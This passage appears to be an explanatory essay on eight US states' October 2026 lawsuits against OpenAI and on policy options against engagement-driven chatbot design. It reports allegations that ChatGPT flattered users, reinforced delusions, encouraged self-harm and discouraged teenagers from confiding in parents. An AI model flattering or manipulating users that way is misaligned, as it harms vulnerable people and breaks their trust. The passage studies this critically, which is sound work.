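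On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that this led ChatGPT to reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. No court had established any of these allegations when the states filed the suits.

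OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Arab News points out that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. Common Sense Media has since reported that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

Agreeable replies alone wouldn't prove the claim about design, since small models can become sycophantic without user feedback. Evidence about why OpenAI chose a particular reward or released a particular version would be much stronger. The reported A/B tests behind the 2025 GPT-4o update are relevant because employees said the winning version brought more people back each day.

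The states rely largely on consumer protection laws, which forbid misleading the public. Nebraska also cites its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, impose penalties and award damages. If the cases proceed, they could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents. A voluntary promise not to optimize for time spent could have legal consequences under consumer protection laws, because a company that broke it might have misled its customers.

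### Whether reminders and labels change the objective

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025. After a long session, users see a message suggesting a break, with a button to keep chatting. This may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change how OpenAI trains the model or which replies it favours. OpenAI also said it would keep adjusting the reminders to feel natural and helpful. If it judged them by how few people found them annoying, it could end up with reminders that hardly anyone acts on.

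Many heavy users wouldn't see a legally required reminder either. The average Character.AI user spends two hours a day on the service, which wouldn't reach California's three-hour mark even in a single sitting.

Disclosures have a similar limit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite an experiment in which labels warning about sycophancy changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on their belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair a relationship.

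If every session had to end after a set time, companies would gain nothing from replies designed to keep people longer than that. But the limit would also interrupt useful work, and companies would still gain by bringing users back the next day. A law could instead ban companies from using session length and return visits as training rewards or as reasons to release a new version. Companies might then switch to a measure such as the number of questions answered, which also rises when people stay longer. Inspectors would therefore have to check how closely each permitted measure correlates with the banned ones.
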